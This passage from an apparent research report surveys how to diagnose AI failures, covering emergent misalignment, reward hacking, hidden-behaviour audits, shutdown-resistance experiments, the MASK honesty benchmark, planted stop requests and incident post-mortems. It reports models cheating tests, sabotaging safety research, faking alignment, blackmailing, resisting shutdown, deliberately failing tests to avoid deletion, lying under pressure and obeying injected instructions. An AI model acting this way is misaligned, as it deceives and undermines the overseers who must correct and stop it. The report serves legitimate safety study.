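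Dubiński and colleagues found the most serious problem for diagnosis by asking fine-tuned models the usual questions, then repeating them with cues that resembled the training data, such as a remark about preparing materials for a class or an instruction to answer as Python text.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With cues from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
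| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

In GPT-4.1, the legitimate purpose in the teaching control seems to have tied the misaligned disposition to a context rather than preventing it. GPT-4o showed little of this (0.3 per cent with the class cue). Even hundreds of reruns of an ordinary question might have revealed almost no misalignment in the models trained on mixed data. Retraining on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them with the insecure code. When GPT-4o received 10,000 good examples after the insecure code, its misalignment rate with the Python cue fell to 0.41 per cent.

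### How a gap in the tests becomes a disposition

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. Developers are more likely to create a bad disposition through reward hacking, where a model earns reward by gaming its score. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models on coding tasks they could cheat on. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

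MacDiarmid and colleagues then told models during training that the hack was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still cheated, but the cheating did not lead to broader misalignment. This was the most reliable remedy they tried.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into the code, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. They ran each version of the training five times.

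| Version of the training | Learned to cheat | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with loopholes | Yes | Rose as cheating spread |
| Tests with loopholes, plus a statement that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| Repaired tests | No | No comparable rise |

The misalignment tests included two scenarios unrelated to passing software tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

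These results show how a specification gap can turn into a disposition. During training, some attempts use a trick that the tests fail to rule out, and the reward makes such attempts more likely until the model cheats almost every time. If nothing in the instructions makes the trick legitimate, the model may also become more willing to deceive and sabotage elsewhere. Fixing the tests before training would prevent all this, but fixing them later would not correct a model that has already learned to cheat. The failure of such a model originates in a specification gap, but the model's state when it fails is best labeled a learned disposition.

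Researchers are still uncertain how often the last step happens. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers trained a model on real coding tasks it could cheat on, it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Inoculation may also hide a trait instead of removing it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained with inoculation prompting on insecure code behaved well by default, but the instruction "You write insecure code" brought back some of the misalignment.

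Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to cheating before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view, even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had neither the documents nor the inoculation prompt. An investigator who relied on the model's stated views would have expected it to score lower than those models.

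### Blind tests with a known answer

Researchers can also hide a disposition in a model and ask others to find it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams investigated a model trained to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would find other flaws.

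AuditBench uses many more models and replaces the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

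| Agent's access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that generates varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More access to the model did not always help. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which misled the investigating agent. This is another reason to distrust confessions such as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. The best method had the model complete text outside the usual chat format and required no access to its internals.

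Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged across tools. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent.

Both figures overstate how well the agent would do on a real failure, because it was allowed ten guesses and every model had something to find. In a real investigation, the right answer is often that the model has no hidden disposition. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models. Their blinded team correctly labelled only one of five models when it could prompt them and inspect their internals, and two of five when it could also train them. Random guessing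 would get two and a half right on average. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that auditors can raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

### Persona vectors and other internal signs

A disposition that seldom affects the output may still leave a constant mark inside the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors to look for such marks. To find one for "evil", they ran a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, recorded its internal activity, and took the difference between the averages:

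persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a direction in the model's internal activity, and an investigator can check how far the activity lies along it before or after fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors and notes that researchers can extract one using only a written description of the trait. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such directions, and they offered this shift as an explanation of emergent misalignment.

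The OpenAI study found related evidence with another technique, which breaks internal activity into separate features. One feature, labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so the feature contributed to the misalignment. It also distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, sometimes before sampled answers revealed a problem. That would be a great advantage over reruns when a disposition appears in only 6 per cent of answers.

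One such sign probably would not work for every kind of misalignment. Li and colleagues extracted "misalignment directions" from models trained on different datasets and compared them on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. A detector built from one known case could therefore miss another. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a normal reading on one vector does not prove that a model is sound.

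### Invented facts as errors of ability and as habits

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training rewards hallucination, which can look like a plain capability error. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a test of truth, if one accepts the statements above some probability and rejects the rest. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore be good at telling true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this around to show that, roughly,

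rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

The inequality leaves out two correction terms, which are small in cases like birthdays. A person's name does not indicate their birthday, so a model cannot learn a pattern that separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This part of the account concerns missing knowledge and would hold even if the training text contained no errors.

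Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each answer correctly. On 1,000 questions, guessing would score about 100 points and produce about 900 false answers, while saying "I don't know" every time would score zero. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to select ones that guess. If each wrong answer lost a point instead, guessing would score about −800.

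Experiments support the claim that training affects how often models guess. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents by reinforcement learning, either on ordinary questions alone or on a mixture in which 20 per cent were unanswerable. The mixture raised refusals from 0.5 to 29.3 per cent, and the share of attempted answers that were right from 47.4 to 57.8 per cent. But the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 47.2 to 42.5 per cent, so the agents probably also declined some questions they would have got right. Reward can also have the opposite effect. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), models became less likely to choose "none of the above" after training had rewarded an invented answer, and further training did not make them forget that answer.

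*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tried to separate inability from incentive more directly. The study put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training and checked whether the cited works existed and supported the answers. In models trained further after pretraining, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a false or misused citation from 34 to 74 per cent. In models that had only been pretrained, the share fell from 9 to 1 per cent, partly because those models seldom cited anything.

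Changing the prompt does not change what a model has learned, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the jump to 74 per cent. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. But a model following a request for two citations will supply more of them, and each additional citation is another chance for fabrication. The study's prediction that later training would raise fabrication most for obscure but real works was wrong. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking, "possibly, but not proven", seems right because the study did not change the reward.

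Confident invention is therefore best described as two failures. Not knowing Kalai's birthday is a capability error, and giving a date anyway is a learned disposition. The date is close to a random draw, so it changed on each attempt, but the model guessed every time. By this report's definition, this habit counts as misalignment when the user has asked for an answer only if the model knows it, although none of this evidence suggests that the model was trying to deceive. A search tool may supply the missing fact, and a change in scoring may reduce the guessing.

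### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers know which flaws they have planted in a model, but flaws outside the laboratory, such as the excessive flattery of a 2025 update to GPT-4o, are unplanned and arise among many other effects of training on varied data. Narrow fine-tuning leaves much clearer traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that their internal activity revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training. Success rates measured on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a method works on unplanned ones, especially if the method inspects a model's internals.

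Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 published organisms and found that their general chat quality had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's. In a separate set of 19, a simple tool for reading internal activity recovered the planted behaviour better when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge. AuditBench also trains its models not to confess, which makes their flaws harder to find, and a natural flaw might not come with any such defence. We therefore don't know whether AuditBench's best tool, which succeeded 58 per cent of the time, would do better or worse on natural flaws.

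Even a perfect model organism would show only that a cause can produce a failure, not that it produced a particular one. Training on insecure code can make a model recommend violence, but so can training on bad medical advice, training on tests with a loophole, or an instruction to play a villain. An investigator who starts from the harmful answer has to rule out the other causes, which may be impossible without the training records.

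## Experiments that change instructions, inputs and setting

Even without training records, an investigator can keep a model fixed, change one thing in its context and see whether the failure goes away. If a clearer instruction stops the failure, the old one probably left something unspecified. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on diagnosing suspicious behaviour, explains why such tests are needed. Behaviour alone can't establish misalignment, because confusion can lead to the same action. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it is hard to know what a change really alters.

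Experiments of this kind have traced much of AI assistants' resistance to being shut down to unclear instructions. They are less useful for measuring how much each of several causes contributes to a failure, because the causes often do most of their damage in combination.

### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some models kept working after being told they were about to be shut down. Each model was partway through a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer further problems.

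*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's later results for 13 models. The three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message also told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to allow a shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when an instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

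Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| To finish the maths problems | 7% |
| Also that a shutdown notice might come and it must comply | 84% |
| Also that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
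| Also that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Attempts to submit answers early or save work counted as non-compliance, so the first figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs. For the same reason, their rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

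The last row is the most informative because the model never resisted after finishing its work. If its goal had been to keep running for its own sake, it would have had the same reason to resist then as before. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that the test is better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of a model pursuing its own goals.

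The successful instruction set a clear priority and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because the model had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, but both filled gaps in the specification.

The same instructions stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. In a small replication for BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, o4-mini resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with the clarified prompt. Zero in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, by the rule of three in the section on reruns.

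Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they also attributed most of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks. They noted that giving shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that enough searching will turn up a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one does not fully explain the behaviour.

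People still disagree about how worrying a drive to complete tasks is. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that resisting shutdown because it helps with a task is exactly the reasoning safety theorists have long feared, and that instructions fix only one instance of it. Another replied that resisting shutdown to finish the current task is much narrower than a general tendency to stay switched on, and that the narrower tendency explains all the results.

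The evidence supports both a gap in the instructions and a disposition in the models as causes. An unclear instruction leaves the model a choice, and training determines what it chooses. All 13 models faced the same conflict, but their rates of resistance differed widely, and that difference must come from the models. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, reports that Palisade also found that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved from the user's message to the system prompt. Missing information can't explain this increase, because the models received the instruction in both cases.

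### Later shutdown tests

It can also be unclear who sent a stop request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of agents at work and let seven current models check whether each request carried a trusted operator's signature. On a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0 per cent of cases without this check and in none with it. For the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, the rate fell from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve, with a rate of 6.7 per cent without the check and 8.5 per cent with it.

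The system also named the trusted operator and gave agents explicit options to stop, postpone or refuse, so the signature check may not account for all of the improvement. Some failures remained, in which agents confirmed that a request was genuine but kept working, often saying that they had unfinished work.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found signs of self-protection, using different scenarios. It gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to file a safety report that would get them deactivated. The models tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

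Zhang and colleagues then changed one pressure at a time in 12 of the scenarios. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, it blocked the outcome in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 24 per cent. Cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of episodes, while cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases in which it cited the task and left those in which it cited its own fate unchanged. The two kinds of resistance therefore seem to have partly different causes.

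Pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the agent itself would be removed gave mixed results. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. But they resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent) than when it would remove them (51 per cent).

These results are compatible with Google DeepMind's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda mentioned wiping the model only after making the instructions clear, which tests for a survival drive strong enough to override a clear order. In the newer scenarios, the person lets the agent decide, so a weaker preference can determine the outcome. The two sets of experiments also used different models.

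### Gaps in developers' written rules

The shutdown tests were a search for a gap after a failure, whereas *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) searched developers' written rules for gaps before anyone had reported a failure. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which an assistant had to favour one value over another, then compared the answers of 12 models.

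Researchers found principles that contradicted each other, wording that models interpreted differently, and rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a poor one. Scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times as many rule violations as others. Developers can therefore use disagreement to decide which passages to rewrite first.

Disagreement between models suggests that a rule is unclear but doesn't prove it. Models from different developers also differed systematically in which values they favoured, so two models may disagree about a clear rule because of their training. If every model fills a gap in a rule the same way, there will be no disagreement to reveal it. To show that a rule caused a failure, developers would have to rewrite it and run the same scenario again, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with the shutdown instruction.

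### Comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure

A false statement may come from ignorance or dishonesty. To tell which, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models about the same fact in two settings. In one, the prompt gave the model a reason to lie, such as a job writing publicity for a company with something to hide. In the other, they asked neutrally several times to see whether the model had a stable answer, which the benchmark treats as its belief.

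The Replit agent's false claim that a rollback would not work shows how the comparison works.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It works | It works | Honest and accurate |
| It doesn't work | It doesn't work | Honest but inaccurate |
| It works | It doesn't work | Lie |
| Changes between attempts | Either | No stable belief, so not a lie |

If the agent had given the same wrong answer to neutral questions, the missing documentation would be the more likely explanation. Correct answers to those questions would make ignorance much less plausible.

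Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. This supports treating accuracy and honesty as separate properties.

Scores have since spread out. In October 2026, honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard ranged from about 42 to 96 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, o1-Pro 61.6 and Mistral Medium 3 42.6. The best score has barely changed since September 2025, when it was 96.1, according to Scale AI's *MASK* page.

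The leaderboard also lists scores for the same model under different reasoning settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 without extended reasoning and 82.1 with it. But more reasoning did not help OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The score counts every response that isn't a lie, so a high score is not quite a measure of honesty. Models evade the question or lack a stable belief in about 25 to 35 per cent of cases. If the figure is 30 per cent, 70 of every 100 responses remain. A model that scores 96 lies in 4 of those 70, or about 6 per cent, while a model that scores 50 lies in 50 of them, or about 71 per cent.

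There is also doubt about whether these are lies. A commenter on a Center for AI Safety newsletter objected that more capable models may just be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. The prompts give this objection some support. In most categories, 15 to 25 per cent of them directly ask the model to contradict what it believes, and in the disinformation category about half do. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer. A model that writes a false press statement on request has done what its user intended, though probably not what its developer intended. MASK is good at ruling out ignorance, but it doesn't establish that a model would deceive its own user unprompted.

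### Attacks as triggers

An attacker may hide instructions in material an assistant reads (prompt injection), or a user may write a message designed to make the model break its developer's rules (a jailbreak). Both work because the model receives rules, requests and reading material in the same context and has to work out which parts it should obey.

Removing the attacker's text usually restores normal behaviour, but changing the model while keeping the text suggests that the attack is not the whole cause. Biyani and colleagues planted a stop request in files and query results that agents read during a task. The request did not come from the operator, so stopping was the failure. None of the models in the table could verify requests.

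| Model | Failed to obey genuine requests | Obeyed planted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The same planted text stopped Gemini in most runs and Qwen in none, so the attack worked by triggering a tendency to stop that Gemini already had. Developers want a model to stop when the operator asks, so this tendency is not simply a flaw. Qwen seems to have resisted the attack partly because it often keeps going after stop requests of any kind.

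These results support the earlier description of an attack as a trigger. An attack still deserves its own label, because an attacker chooses the input to exploit a weakness, and a filter can block that input without fixing the weakness. But developers should still look for the cause after applying the label. If one model fails on text that others withstand, its developer has something to fix in the model or its instructions. There is less reason to blame one model's training if the same text works on every model.

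### Why the causes' shares do not add up

Suppose a company tests a mail assistant with and without an attacker's message, and with and without a clear rule about requests inside incoming mail. These invented figures show how often the assistant leaks a file.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | 1% | 5% |
| No clear rule | 2% | 40% |

With an attack and no clear rule, the assistant leaks a file in 40 per cent of sessions. Removing the attack would lower the rate to 2 per cent and prevent 38/40, or 95 per cent, of the leaks. Adding the rule would lower it to 5 per cent and prevent 35/40, or 87.5 per cent. The two shares add up to 182.5 per cent because most of the leaks need both causes, so either remedy prevents them.

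Starting from the safest cell does not solve the problem. The attack alone adds 4 percentage points to the 1 per cent baseline and the missing rule alone adds 1, but together they add 39. The other 34 points appear only when both causes are present. An analyst could average each cause's effect over the two orders in which the causes can be added, which gives the attack (4 + 38)/2 = 21 points and the missing rule (1 + 35)/2 = 18. These add up to 39, but the split is a convention and doesn't show the company how many leaks either remedy would prevent.

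The answer also depends on how common attacks are. If the assistant has no clear rule and 1 session in 100 contains an attack, 10,000 sessions produce 100 × 0.40 + 9,900 × 0.02 = 238 leaks. Blocking every attack would prevent 38 of them, or 16 per cent. Adding the rule would prevent 134, or 56 per cent. The rule is therefore the better remedy in ordinary use, although blocking attacks looked better in the test with an attack in every session.

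*Propensity Inference*, summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, randomly switched 12 features of the situation on and off in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. Six features, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, were strategic, meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave. Each group explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour. But the institute warns that a different choice of features might have given a different split, so the result does not mean that half of all such failures are misalignment.

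### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

Some failures appear only when several copies of a model work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, keeping the model fixed and changing whether one agent or a team did the job. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety goal and the cost goal.

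Teams of agents gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or its results on another task.

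Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Pooled across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. These three behaviours statistically explained 84 per cent of that gap, which fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for them. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

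The 84 per cent is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned agents to work alone or in teams but only observed whether the agents tested and fixed the program. The model that labelled these behaviours had to quote evidence for each label, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could introduce the hindsight bias that Dekker describes in accident investigators.

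The remedies test this more directly. Group chats, mutual review and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. This worked with nearly every model in both software tasks. In the consulting tasks, a similar combination also worked best with Opus 4.1.

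This failure doesn't fit neatly under any one of the six causes. It resembles a specification gap because nobody had assigned responsibility for the whole system, but a single agent usually checked anyway without being assigned to. The agents had also learned in training to stay within their assigned tasks, which is often what users want. The closest match is an organisational cause in HFACS, and the best remedy was also an organisational change.

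### The warning against reading motives into contrived tests

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats mistakes from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

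Summerfield and colleagues object that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper controls, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in terms of what models want or believe. They also point out that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline, because random variation alone will produce some bad outputs.

Their most useful example is a model that is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. This has the same structure as a model wavering between finishing its task and shutting down, but nobody would see it as a threat to humanity. Much of the alarm about the shutdown case may come from its menacing story. In a well-known test in which a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had also closed off the model's other ways of reaching its goal.

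The Google DeepMind results support this criticism, because the resistance disappeared once the instructions no longer conflicted. The finding that agents protected an ordinary tool more often than themselves also supports it. But Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and some of the evidence has remained under better controls.

The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues also work, designed its 12-factor study to answer two similar criticisms: that researchers go looking for bad behaviour, and that innocent explanations often fit what they find. On average, models misbehaved more when they had a stronger incentive. Giving a model a goal changed the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did implying that its operators had a different goal. The institute takes this as partial support for genuine misalignment in those situations.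 But it accepts that a conflict between goals may simply draw a model's attention to the harmful option, in which case the model need not be pursuing a goal of its own.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This comparison groups runs by what the model wrote, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. When Zhang and colleagues told agents they were being evaluated, self-preservation fell only from 68 to 60 per cent. Suspicion of a test therefore probably doesn't explain most of the self-preservation, although being told about a test may not have the same effect as recognising one.

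## Incidents whose causes were investigated

Developers can sometimes find out why an assistant failed in real use by examining its server logs, code, prompts and training records. When they publish their explanations, readers can check whether the visible symptom would have revealed the cause. In the incidents below, the symptom usually narrowed the possible causes without identifying the actual one, and it misled people most when the output seemed to express a motive. Nearly all the explanations come from the companies responsible, which had reasons to prefer some causes to others. Companies also rarely publish accounts of failures they couldn't explain.

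### Faults in the software around a model

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. Some replies started sensibly and then slid into invented words or a mixture of English and Spanish. Users wrote that it was having a stroke or losing its mind. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, a change meant to improve the product had introduced a bug that caused the routines computing the model's output to return wrong results on some configurations of graphics chips. A model handles tokens as numbers, so slightly wrong numbers produced nonsensical sequences of words. The nonsense stopped after OpenAI corrected the software. Before the post-mortem, some users had reasonably guessed that OpenAI had set the temperature too high.

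The symptom still helped narrow down the cause. Chance in sampling is unlikely to cause trouble for many users within hours, and it is hard to imagine training that rewards gibberish. But no one could tell from the text alone whether the cause was a bad temperature setting or a faulty routine, since both fill an answer with improbable tokens.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse, and many suspected the company of quietly weakening the models to save computing power. In its September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand and described three overlapping bugs.

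| Bug | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | Correct the routing |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | Undo the change and test for unexpected characters |
| Compiler fault | The software sometimes picked out the wrong set of likeliest tokens | Undo the change and use an exact method instead of an approximate one |

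The symptoms of these bugs resembled those of other causes. The routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could see repeated failures that looked like a disposition of the model, while another saw none. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, as it could with a decoding accident.

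Anthropic's quality tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated errors. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The decline had more than one cause, and its symptoms differed from platform to platform, so the complaints did not point to a single explanation.

In April 2026, Anthropic published another post-mortem, on its coding agent, Claude Code. Users again suspected that the model had been weakened, but the company traced their complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default level of reasoning, a system prompt instruction to be brief, and a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from its context. The bug made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive, which looks like a capability error, although the model's ability had not changed. Anthropic reversed the first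 two changes and fixed the bug.

### Agreement among engineers who hold the logs

Engineers can agree closely on the causes of service failures when they have the records. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. They had incident records, post-mortem reports and server logs.

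| Category | Incidents | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | Faulty machines, wrong deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 6 | Trouble during a rollout, badly set alerts |

Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. To check their labels, the study had a random sample of 31 incidents independently relabelled, and kappa was 0.89. This is far above the 0.67 that both Ergai's safety professionals and Jiao's coders of news reports reached, but the sample was small. If it had the same mix of categories as the whole, chance agreement was about 43 per cent, and a kappa of 0.89 means that 29 of the 31 labels matched. One more mismatch would have lowered kappa to 0.83. The study reports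 a 95 per cent interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

The task was also easier than diagnosing an assistant's behaviour. When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in its written summary, so two people could agree just by reading the same summary. About three quarters of the incidents produced a server error code, and no category covered what a model was inclined to do. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that engineers with logs can tell infrastructure faults apart, but not that they can tell a fault from a model's disposition.

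In 75 of the 156 incidents, the engineers only monitored the problem, often because it was temporary or corrected itself. A failure that disappears on a rerun may therefore still have been a fault in the service.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users. The model praised absurd business plans and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Some critics saw the flattery as a deliberate attempt to keep people talking to the product.

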